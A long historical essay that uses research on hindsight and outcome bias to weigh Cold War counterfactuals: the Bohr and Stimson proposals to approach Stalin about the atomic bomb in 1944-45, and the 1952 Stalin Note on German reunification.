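Psychologists usually report the size of hindsight bias as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Rebecca Guilbault and her colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a d of 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't.

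Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments have produced conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect, averaging 0.60. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, registered their method in advance and repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Their pooled comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which is not evidence that the bias is absent.

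Taken together, the studies are evidence of a moderate bias that varies with the person and the task. They don't justify dismissing a historian's conclusion just because the historian knew the outcome. Most of the participants spent a few minutes on a short text about something unfamiliar, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how much the bias affects a scholar who has worked on Soviet foreign policy for thirty years.

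### When hindsight is simply knowledge

People should sometimes raise their estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour. The fifth ball is blue, which is evidence that the urn contains a higher proportion of blue balls than the first four draws suggested. Under Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of blue balls drawn and two to the number of draws, the estimated chance of blue rises from 3/6 to 4/7, or from 50 to 57 per cent.

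Hindsight bias may even be a side effect of learning. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned only about other objects of the same kind, according to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication of their work. Participants' estimates for new objects improved at the same time.

Whether historians should use later knowledge therefore depends on the claim. When judging an agreement claim, they can use everything now known about Stalin, but when judging a failure-to-test claim, they may use only what Truman's government knew or could have found out. Fischhoff's second and third experiments matter most for failure-to-test claims, because he told the students to ignore the outcome when answering and they mostly failed to do so.

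### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out rather than by what was known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, with only twenty participants in their first experiment. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people, using a method registered in advance.

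The participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survived the operation, this was a reasonable gamble, since it offered an average of 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with ten without surgery. Some participants were told the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those told of a success rated the same decision much more highly, with effects between 0.77 and 1.1. Even among people who said the outcome should not count, the effect was 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

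These effects are larger than the usual estimates of hindsight bias, and they can directly distort a failure-to-test claim. A reader who knows that the two sides later built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons will tend to think worse of Truman for not approaching Stalin in 1945. Although the arms race shows how much was at stake, it doesn't show that Truman misjudged the odds that an approach would succeed.

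Outcome bias can also make people less critical of a decision. Germany reunited in 1990 as a democracy inside NATO, and people who have that outcome in mind may think the Western governments were wise to reject the Stalin Note in 1952, though those who think of the East Germans who spent the next 38 years under a dictatorship may think the rejection was foolish. The ministers who had to answer the note could not know either outcome.

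### The missile crisis, divided into six

Fischhoff's participants were students, but Tetlock and Lebow tested specialists in world politics. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) reports their experiment on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The experts looked back and estimated, for successive days of the crisis, how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely a more violent one had been. The two estimates should add up to 100 per cent, and they came close when the experts treated the violent endings as a single category.

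Tetlock and Lebow divided the violent endings into six narrower categories, based on such things as where the fighting took place and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The experts' estimates for the six categories added up to far more than their estimate for violence as a whole. Together with the estimate for peace, they came to well over 100 per cent.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of peace on a certain day at 70 per cent and the chance of any kind of violence at 35 per cent. The total is 105 per cent, which is a small error. The expert then considers six kinds of violence separately and gives each only 10 per cent. The estimate for violence is now 60 per cent and the total is 130, although the expert has learned nothing new about October 1962. Scaling the figures down to a total of 100 doesn't remove the effect, since the estimate for violence still rises from 33 per cent to 46.

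People who argue that a chance was missed can make the same error. A writer might describe one agreement in which Truman and Stalin banned the bomb, another in which they limited it, and a third in which they postponed testing it. Each may seem to have a 15 or 20 per cent chance. A settlement does become more likely when there are more routes to it, as with Norland and Sudland, but dividing the same possibilities more finely should not raise the total probability. Adding detail to a single story can also make it more convincing while making it less probable.

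Tetlock and Lebow found that experts differed in which error they were prone to. Those who preferred simple, general explanations and firm conclusions tended to reject the idea that a famous event had nearly gone another way. Experts who were more comfortable with ambiguity accepted more of these near misses and were less prone to see everything as inevitable. But dividing up the alternatives also inflated their estimates of how likely those alternatives were by more, which left them more willing to believe too many at once.

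Political beliefs also affected experts' judgments. In studies Tetlock published in 1999, liberal experts were more willing to believe that the Soviet Union could have become milder under different leaders, while conservatives were more willing to believe that the Cold War would have lasted longer without Reagan. He also asked experts to react to imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin archives. They were more critical of the research when the discovery contradicted their beliefs. Agreement among historians who share the same politics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although their politics don't make their conclusion wrong.

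### Was the end of the Cold War inevitable?

Writers still disagree about how much choice Soviet leaders had in the 1980s. In Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026), a collection of answers to a question about common misunderstandings, the first contributor rejects the belief that the Soviet Union had to end the conflict, arguing that the country had roughly matched the United States in military strength since the early 1970s and had supported the spread of communism even when it was much weaker. If weakness forced Soviet leaders to make concessions, they would have made them in the late 1940s, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons.

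This is a good argument against the simplest version of inevitability, and it fits the surprise that Leffler and most other people felt when the Cold War ended. But their surprise doesn't prove that the end was improbable, because they may have known too little about the Soviet economy or Gorbachev to see how likely it was. Hindsight bias is a reason to check a claim that something had to happen, but the claim may still be right.

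Another contributor argues against the idea that Russia is authoritarian and expansionist by nature, citing the changes in Soviet policy under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. But the contributor still thinks a confrontation was certain once Stalin had subordinated Central and Eastern Europe by 1948, although its intensity and length remained open. On this view, which is close to Jervis's, nobody could have prevented the Cold War in 1953, but somebody might have shortened it or made it less dangerous.

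A third contributor disputes the belief that nuclear deterrence kept the peace, because archives from the Eastern bloc show no Soviet intention to attack. People who know that no nuclear war took place find it natural to credit the policy governments were following. The same knowledge can make risky decisions look safe. Fischhoff pointed out that the absence of a nuclear war in the 1960s disproves only an estimate of 100 per cent, so nobody can refute a person who puts the chance at zero, 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent.

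### What reduces the distortion?

Asking people to ignore the outcome achieves very little. The slight reduction in Fischhoff's second experiment was not statistically significant.

Written forecasts from the time are more useful because they don't depend on memory. For 1953, a historian can look for what intelligence analysts, ambassadors and journalists expected in the weeks after Stalin's death, before they knew how his successors would behave. The document has to be dated before the outcome. Having made a forecast does not prevent the bias, since Fischhoff and Beyth found about the same bias in students who had stated their predictions as in students who had made none. Contemporary forecasts can still be wrong, and most predict what will happen under existing policy. An analyst who expected no change in Moscow may never have considered how its leaders would answer a serious offer.

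Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied people who had just learned the result of a scientific experiment and found that the bias shrank when they had to explain how the opposite result could have occurred. (Chen and colleagues later confirmed the bias itself in this setting, with an effect of 0.40.) In 1988 Hal Arkes and his colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and also found less hindsight bias among those who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis.

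Considering too many alternatives can increase hindsight bias. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker returned to the war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked people to list ways it could have ended differently. Listing two reduced the bias. Listing ten increased it, apparently because people found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending had been likely. Tetlock and Lebow's experts made the opposite error and judged alternatives too likely when the researchers supplied them. A historian would probably do best to write down two or three serious alternatives, including at least one that was worse than what happened, and make all the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

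Historians can go beyond predicting what a closed file will contain and say in advance what evidence would refute their claim. For someone who believes that Stalin would have accepted inspection of his atomic programme, that evidence might be an instruction to refuse inspection on any terms. The case for this practice is indirect. Tetlock's experts found faults in research after seeing that they disliked its results, and a written commitment makes that harder to do unnoticed. The commitment doesn't help much with files the historian has already read, but a colleague who hasn't seen them could still set the test.

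## Could an early approach to Moscow in 1945 have prevented the atomic arms race?

To test the claim that an early approach to Moscow could have prevented the arms race, a historian would first have to say which approach was supposed to have worked. Between the spring of 1944 and the autumn of 1945, at least five people or groups in the West urged their leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb or to put it under international control. Their proposals differed, and during that period the Soviet bomb programme grew from a laboratory project into a national priority. No American or British leader put any of these proposals to Stalin, so nobody knows how he would have answered. The Soviet evidence suggests that he would have built a bomb in any case, but it counts against some proposals more than others.

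### Bohr and the Hyde Park memorandum

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in the autumn of 1943. In England he learned of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb with British help. In May 1944 he wrote to Churchill, describing the project's progress and warning that the weapon could change relations between states (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944).

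Bohr later published parts of his wartime memoranda in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). In the first memorandum, dated 3 July 1944, he wrote that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the wartime allies to consult early because he thought working together against this danger would build trust on other matters. In March 1945 he wrote that control would require giving scientists everywhere full access to one another's discoveries, opening every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, to international control, and having a standing committee of experts adjust the rules as the technology changed.

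Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt but persuaded neither. On 18 or 19 September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders initialled a short memorandum rejecting the suggestion that the world be told about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The text is in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.

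Churchill was the firmer of the two. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023), senior British officials tried during 1944 to discuss the bomb's wartime use and postwar control with Washington. The paper argues that Churchill rebuffed these officials because he badly wanted a close union with the Americans and had little understanding of how much the bomb would change.

Roosevelt's position is harder to determine. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, met him a few days later and recorded the conversation in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944). Roosevelt was worried about security and wanted to know how far Bohr could be trusted. Bush believed that Bohr's ideas included using the bomb as a threat against Germany and leaving it under British and American control after the war. Bush was one of the best-informed men in Washington, but he had misunderstood the proposal, as Bohr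 had written nearly the opposite. On 25 September Bush told Stimson that the president seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through", as he reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park memorandum to any of his advisers, and when he died in April 1945, Truman became president without knowing it existed. The responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph, which arrived with a covering note from Churchill.

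### From Bush and Conant to Potsdam

Bush and the chemist James Conant had independently reached a view close to Bohr's. In September 1944 they told Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. The US Department of Energy's official history, *First Steps Toward International Control*, describes their plan for a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the plan to Roosevelt. In October Bush was working on the control of biological weapons, partly to try out rules that he and Conant might later recommend for the bomb, according to *Biological Warfare* (2012).

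In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise Truman on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued that the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to press ahead with production and use the American monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, surprised his colleagues by suggesting they invite two Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum.

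The following month, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck argued in the Franck Report that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place would make an arms race inevitable unless there was international control. The committee's scientific advisers disagreed about the demonstration, but in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The committee then agreed unanimously that, if a suitable opportunity arose, Truman should tell the Russians that the weapon was nearly ready and that he expected to use it against Japan (quoted in The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?*).

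Truman had that opportunity in July, when he met Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin. By then Stimson himself had doubts. In a paper he gave Truman there, he advised the president to "go slowly" in any disclosure and to consider how the American lead might help make the Soviet state less repressive.

On 24 July, after the day's session, Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* on the conversation collects four Western accounts and states that no official record has been found. Truman remembered Stalin saying that he was glad and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. None of the four Western accounts has Truman describing the weapon as atomic or suggesting talks about it.

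### Stimson's proposal of September 1945

Stimson changed his mind again after Hiroshima. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he wrote that he no longer thought the bomb could be used to pressure the Soviet Union into changing its system. He thought demanding internal reforms in exchange for sharing atomic energy would only cause resentment.

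Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, go directly to Moscow with an offer. The Americans would stop improving and making bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. They would also lock up the bombs they already had if all three governments promised never to use one without the agreement of the other two. The three might also share what they learned about peaceful uses of atomic energy. Stimson conceded that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get a bomb somewhat sooner, but he argued that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He thought it riskier to go on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether they would be willing partners when they succeeded.

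Two features of the memorandum matter for judging whether it could have worked. Stimson insisted on talking to Moscow directly because he believed the Soviets would not take a conference of many small nations seriously. His terms also did not include inspection.

The cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Much of the discussion was about whether to share information about the bomb, which was not central to Stimson's proposal. According to the Department of Energy, James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Robert Patterson, who took over Stimson's department, backed Stimson in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and pointed out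 that the proposal did not involve revealing how to make a bomb.

Truman had told Stimson he agreed about taking Russia into American confidence, but he did not act on this. On 3 October he told Congress that he would begin with Britain and Canada. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with other countries. The *TASS Digest, 'The Mexican Press about Byrnes' Statement; etc.'* (1945), a digest of foreign press reports from 12 October in Stalin's personal files, covered the refusal. In November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers adopted a plan by Bush for control in stages, which a United Nations commission would work out. The stages resembled what Stimson wanted, but he had warned against using that kind of forum.

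### What Moscow knew, and what Stalin ordered

Stalin would not have learned of the bomb from any of these approaches, because Soviet agents had already reported on it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, said that a Soviet agent obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small research project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov came to lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet agents also reported a date for the first test, which was wrong by six days.

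Stalin still didn't treat the bomb project as urgent. Holloway estimated that at most about a thousand people were working on it in early 1945. In May Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people, including support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), neither Stalin nor Beria nor Molotov, the foreign minister, yet understood the part the bomb would soon play in international relations.

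Hiroshima changed that. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee of nine to build a bomb as fast as possible and a new directorate to run the plants. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov. He made this offer when the war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

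When Stalin signed the decree, his government didn't know where it would find enough uranium. The large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany were not discovered until 1946. A leader who might have traded the bomb away would have had good reason to explore a bargain then, since he couldn't be sure of ever building a bomb. Stalin instead committed scarce resources to the project before he knew it could succeed, which is stronger evidence of what he wanted than anything he said in public.

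The decree came three weeks before Stimson's memorandum, so Stalin would have had to reverse a decision he had just made to accept Stimson's offer. Bohr wrote his first memorandum in July 1944, more than a year before Stalin made that decision.

### How Stalin read a friendly offer

Stimson wanted to reach Stalin before American threats damaged relations, but he had very little time. On the day he handed Truman his memorandum, foreign ministers opened a conference in London on peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes went with what Stimson called "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". Molotov represented the Soviet Union, and Stalin directed him by cable, often more than once a day.

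Pechatnov (1999) published long extracts from these cables in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. The cables are good evidence because the two men were writing privately about decisions they still had to make. Pechatnov concluded that Stalin was pushy and tough because he thought this was the best way to reduce the value of the American bomb.

Other evidence fits this reading. Molotov joked at the conference about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and in 1946 Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. But Pechatnov inferred the motive. None of the London cables he quotes mentions the bomb, and Stalin had other reasons to be difficult. His government had been working on a claim to Italy's colonies since 1944, before Hiroshima, and he would probably have defended his client governments in Romania and Bulgaria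 whatever weapons the Americans had.

The cables reveal more about how Stalin responded to an offer. On 20 September, the day before the cabinet discussed Stimson's plan, Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union only four years earlier, and Molotov advised Stalin to support the idea if the Americans made some concessions on the Balkans.

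Stalin answered that Byrnes had four hidden aims, including distracting Moscow from what the Americans were doing in Japan and getting Soviet consent to an equal American role in Europe. He told Molotov to insist on a pact against Japan first. A week later he warned that any American concessions might be bait for larger Soviet ones, and told Molotov to show "absolute adamancy" even if the Americans made them.

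This is the pattern of mistrust that Larson described. It is also the closest thing to a test of Stimson's idea, because the United States made an offer in the same month on a matter of real importance to Soviet security. A defender of Stimson could fairly object that Byrnes made the offer while refusing to recognise two Soviet-backed governments, so the episode shows what happened under the policy Stimson opposed. But Truman would have had to settle or set aside those disputes too, so the counterfactual requires changing much more than one letter.

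Two other exchanges support Stimson's case. Stalin was furious that Molotov had let France and China join the discussion of all the treaties, and Pechatnov explains that Stalin preferred to deal with the Americans and British alone. Stimson's three-power approach would have suited him better than the United Nations did. That autumn, soon after the conference collapsed, Stalin also agreed to Truman's proposal that both countries withdraw their troops from Czechoslovakia at the same time. So he could accept a direct, reciprocal American offer, at least when he gave up little by doing so.

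### What historians make of the evidence

Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), traced the problem to Roosevelt, who had heard the case for telling Moscow about the bomb but chose secrecy, so Truman inherited a policy of keeping it as a diplomatic advantage. McGeorge Bundy, who had helped Stimson write his memoirs, emphasized in *Danger and Survival* (1988) how little Western leaders had explored the alternatives. Both wrote before historians could use the Soviet archives, so their evidence mostly concerns what Western governments might have done.

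In 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, promoted a plan for international control of atomic energy. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) opens with the claim that if he had succeeded, "the Cold War might not have been". This assumes that he could have succeeded, and that an agreement on the bomb would have eased the disputes over Germany and Eastern Europe, which had begun before anyone had used an atomic bomb.

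Holloway started out agreeing with Bohr but changed his mind while writing his book. He told the Nuclear Museum that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb and was very unlikely to have seen atomic weapons as a common threat. Holloway still thinks Truman should have told Stalin frankly at Potsdam that he knew the Soviets were also working on a bomb and that the two countries needed to discuss how to handle it after the war. This might have lessened some of the bitterness that followed, but Holloway acknowledged that Stalin might have taken it as a threat from a country that already had the bomb.

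Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are more pessimistic in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). They argue that cooperation on the bomb had to be total, because partial measures would protect nobody, and that no two countries were less ready for it than the United States and the Soviet Union. They add that once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies, cooperation would have been political suicide for Truman.

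Their argument is strong against a ban, because a country that hid even a few bombs would have the honest side at its mercy. The argument is weaker against limited bargains, and the two governments later signed several, including the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. By then, however, each side had an arsenal. In 1945 any freeze would have left the Americans with bombs and the knowledge of how to build more, while the Soviets, who had no bomb, would have been barred from making one.

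Radchenko's more recent book, *To Run the World* (2024), emphasises the Soviet leaders' wish for the United States to recognise them as equals. If that is right, Stalin would have liked Stimson's direct approach, which treated him as one of three partners, but the same wish would have made the terms hard for him to bear.

### What the later talks can show

American and Soviet officials did eventually negotiate about the bomb, and those talks are the nearest thing to a real test of Soviet intentions. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow and secured Soviet agreement to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Holloway described this as little more than a discussion of scheduling. He found it striking that the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for their relations between Hiroshima and June 1946. The Moscow meeting shows only that Stalin would join a forum that required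 no concessions from him.

The commission met in June 1946, and the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the Baruch Plan. It grew out of a report by Acheson and David Lilienthal, under which the United States would have given up its bombs and shared its knowledge. Truman refused to give up the bombs without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added mandatory inspections and sanctions against countries that broke the rules. He also wanted to deny the great powers a veto over those sanctions. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later, and his government insisted on banning the bomb first. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from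 taking effect.

In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. According to the Wilson Center's commentary on the documents, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it lacked any provision for control, and a Soviet scientific adviser had warned the previous month that this made it look weak. Stalin and Molotov had good reason to want a respectable counter-proposal whether or not they wanted an agreement, so Stalin's approval is not strong evidence that a chance was lost. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This recollection is only moderately good evidence because it is so late, but Gromyko had conducted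 the negotiations himself.

Some Americans expected the plan to fail. In 1946 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and helped draft the Acheson-Lilienthal report, told Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Russian one.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is among the works that draw lessons for later technologies from the Baruch Plan. The plan is a weaker guide to how Stalin would have answered an earlier and different offer. By the summer of 1946 his crash programme had been running for ten months, and the American offer was public and included penalties that he could not veto. His refusal doesn't show that he would have turned down a private proposal with no penalties. But an earlier offer would still have faced a closed police state whose leader did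 not want to be without a bomb while the Americans had one. The plan's failure therefore counts more against Bohr's idea, which required an open Soviet Union, than against Stimson's, which did not.

### Bohr's chance and Stimson's chance

The two proposals differ at almost every point that matters to an agreement claim.

| | Bohr, 1944 to early 1945 | Stimson, September 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms | Shared scientific knowledge and international control | A halt to bomb-making, and no use without the consent of all three powers |
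| Inspection | Every major technical enterprise | None mentioned |
| American bomb | Not yet built | Built and used twice |
| What Moscow knew | That the project existed, with growing technical detail | The design of the bomb, and what it did to a city |
| Soviet programme | A small laboratory project | The state's highest priority |
| Main obstacle in the West | Churchill | Byrnes, an unenthusiastic cabinet and Congress |

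The first of the three links, whether leaders could have made the approach, is weak in Bohr's case. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could tell a third country about the bomb without the other's consent. Even if Bohr had won Roosevelt over, Roosevelt would have had to persuade Churchill or break the agreement. Both men had considered telling others and had refused in writing, so a historian who thinks the approach was possible has to assume they would have changed firmly held views.

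Stalin is also unlikely to have agreed to Bohr's terms, which would have opened his laboratories, factories and military plants to foreigners. The best argument for Bohr is that in 1944 Stalin had no crash programme to give up, and the Americans had not yet shown what the bomb could do. But an early approach could even have made things worse. Stalin's spies had given him the facts about the bomb without convincing him of its importance, and a solemn warning from Roosevelt might have convinced him a year before Hiroshima. The strongest part of Bohr's case is that an agreement, once made, could well have lasted, because cheating would have been difficult if Stalin really had opened the country to inspectors.

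Stimson's proposal has the opposite strengths. Truman could easily have made the approach. He had told Stimson he agreed with it, Patterson supported it, and Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, readily accepted Bush's plan that November. The public opinion recorded in the polls would not have prevented a private conversation with Stalin, although persuading Congress to approve any exchange of atomic information would have been hard.

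Stalin might well have signed, because in return for a promise to stop work he would have gained a say over whether the Americans could ever use their bombs. Without inspectors, he could have signed and carried on in secret. His decision to start a crash programme with no assured supply of uranium suggests that he would have done so. The Americans would probably have seen this and asked for inspection, since Stimson had told Truman in June that any control body would need complete power to inspect. The talks would then have run into the same difficulty over inspection that Baruch met a year later.

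Stalin was very unlikely to accept Bohr's terms, though they might have held if he had. He could more easily have accepted Stimson's, but he would probably not have kept to them. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that Truman would make Stimson's offer, a 50 per cent chance that Stalin would then sign it and a 10 per cent chance that the agreement would then last. These figures are guesses, but if they are right, the probability of all three happening, as the claim requires, is 3.5 per cent. Even if the agreement were certain to last once signed, the probability would be only 35 per cent.

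Holloway's smaller suggestion is more plausible: an honest conversation at Potsdam might have left the two governments less suspicious of each other while both built bombs. Truman could have had that conversation without giving up much, and his own advisers had recommended most of it. It might have helped, because Stalin was still trying to avoid offending Truman in mid-September, when he reluctantly approved a visit to America by Marshal Zhukov. But within a week he was looking for traps in an offer to keep Germany disarmed.

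## Was the Stalin Note of March 1952 a real offer to reunite Germany?

No Western leader made Stalin an offer about the bomb in 1945 that could have shown what he wanted, but in 1952 Stalin made an offer himself. The Western governments chose not to find out what he intended by it, and Germans argued about that choice for decades.

### The terms and the timing

By 1952 Germany had been divided into two states for more than two years. Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, led the elected government of the Federal Republic in the west. The Socialist Unity Party (SED), a communist party that relied on Soviet troops, ran the German Democratic Republic (GDR) in the east.

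Zarusky (2002), in *Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952*, summarised Moscow's proposal to the United States, Britain and France on 10 March. Germany would become one sovereign, democratic state with its own army, subject to limits on size and equipment. In return, it would stay out of all alliances and accept the Oder-Neisse line as its permanent eastern border, which meant giving up land that had been German before the war. The four occupying powers would negotiate a peace treaty at a new conference, with an all-German government taking part.

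Moscow did not explain how Germans would elect that government. This mattered because communists in Eastern Europe had been calling their rule "democratic" since 1945. The GDR had proposed all-German elections in the autumn of 1951, but in January 1952 it refused to let a United Nations commission supervise them.

The timing also looked suspicious, though it fits a real offer as well as a delaying tactic. In March, Adenauer and the Western governments were finishing two treaties, which they signed at the end of May. The General Treaty would end most of the occupation of West Germany, and the other would create the European Defence Community (EDC), a joint West European army with West German soldiers in it. A Soviet government that only wanted to delay the treaties would have sent its note then, but so would one that was ready to give up the GDR to keep West Germany out of a Western army,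 because it had to act before the West Germans committed themselves.

### Six months of notes

The day after the note arrived, Adenauer's spokesman dismissed it as an attempt to disrupt European integration that contained nothing to negotiate about. But on 12 March Jakob Kaiser, Adenauer's minister for all-German affairs, said on the radio that the West should examine carefully whether its relations with the East had reached a turning point. A committee of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, supported Kaiser, and the opposition Social Democrats wanted to explore the Soviet position in talks. Paul Sethe, an editor of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, wrote on 14 March that German diplomats should do all they could to find out whether the Russians might be serious.

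The Western governments answered that free elections had to come first, and that the new German government must then be free to act as it chose, including by joining an alliance, which Stalin's terms ruled out.

On 9 April the Soviet government sent a second note, which seemed to make free elections possible and was harder to dismiss. According to Steininger's *Rezension Peter Ruggenthaler (Hrsg.), Stalins großer Bluff*, Acheson, the American secretary of state, no longer thought that an exchange of notes could reveal what the Soviets wanted. If they really were prepared to open their zone, he argued, the West should make them show it, and he planned to propose four-power talks in the next reply. Officials had already drafted questions meant to put pressure on Stalin and were considering November 1952 for all-German elections.

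Adenauer refused, and the Western governments did not propose the talks. He believed joining the West would eventually bring reunification, and he would not trade one for the other. He called the EDC by far the most important event for Europe in hundreds of years, and on 2 June he said no Soviet offer could make him break with the West.

By the end of September each side had sent four notes, but they had still not held a conference. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, thought the West had won what he called the "battle of the notes".

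### From Sethe to Steininger

In 1956 Sethe turned his criticism into a book, *Zwischen Bonn und Moskau* ("Between Bonn and Moscow"). He argued that the Soviet leaders genuinely feared encirclement, especially after the German invasion of 1941, and that Western rearmament had made this fear worse. He thought that until they tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, they were weak and therefore willing to make concessions. By insisting on elections first, he argued, the West had in effect asked Moscow to hand over the GDR before anyone had discussed Germany's military status, and so had wasted the chance of an armed, neutral Germany with guarantees from the great powers.

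Parliament took up the argument on the night of 23 January 1958. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, called the missed chance a legend and said that Sethe had done most to create it. Two of Chancellor Adenauer's former ministers then attacked him. Thomas Dehler, his justice minister in 1952, largely followed Sethe's argument. Gustav Heinemann, his first interior minister, accused him of carelessly gambling away that year's possibilities. The speeches changed no policy, but they made a great impression. The historian Hans-Peter Schwarz later wrote that the slogan of the missed opportunities had sunk into the subconscious of a whole generation, at least as a question.

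Sethe, Dehler and their opponents all lacked Soviet documents. Sethe and Dehler inferred what Moscow wanted from what they thought it feared, and they made their case after years of continued division had made the refusal look damaging. Some scholars in the 1960s blamed Bonn's rigid view of communism for its failure to recognise a real opening, while others argued that Soviet aims had long been the same. According to Zarusky, both sides had run out of new arguments by the early 1980s.

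The historian Hermann Graml was the first to use the American files. In 1977 he had argued that the note was an alibi Stalin could point to while treating the division of Germany as permanent. In his 1981 article "The Legend of the Missed Opportunity", he wrote that Moscow had never made an acceptable offer and had not made the diplomatic effort one would expect from a government that meant what it proposed. He also thought Adenauer had very little influence on the Western powers' response.

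Steininger disagreed in 1985, in a large edition of British and American documents. He found that London and Washington had for a time been ready to examine the offer, mainly because they worried about German opinion, and that Adenauer had stopped them. Three years later Nikolaus Meyer-Landrut showed that the French government had also opposed the Soviet terms, for its own reasons and without needing Adenauer to persuade it.

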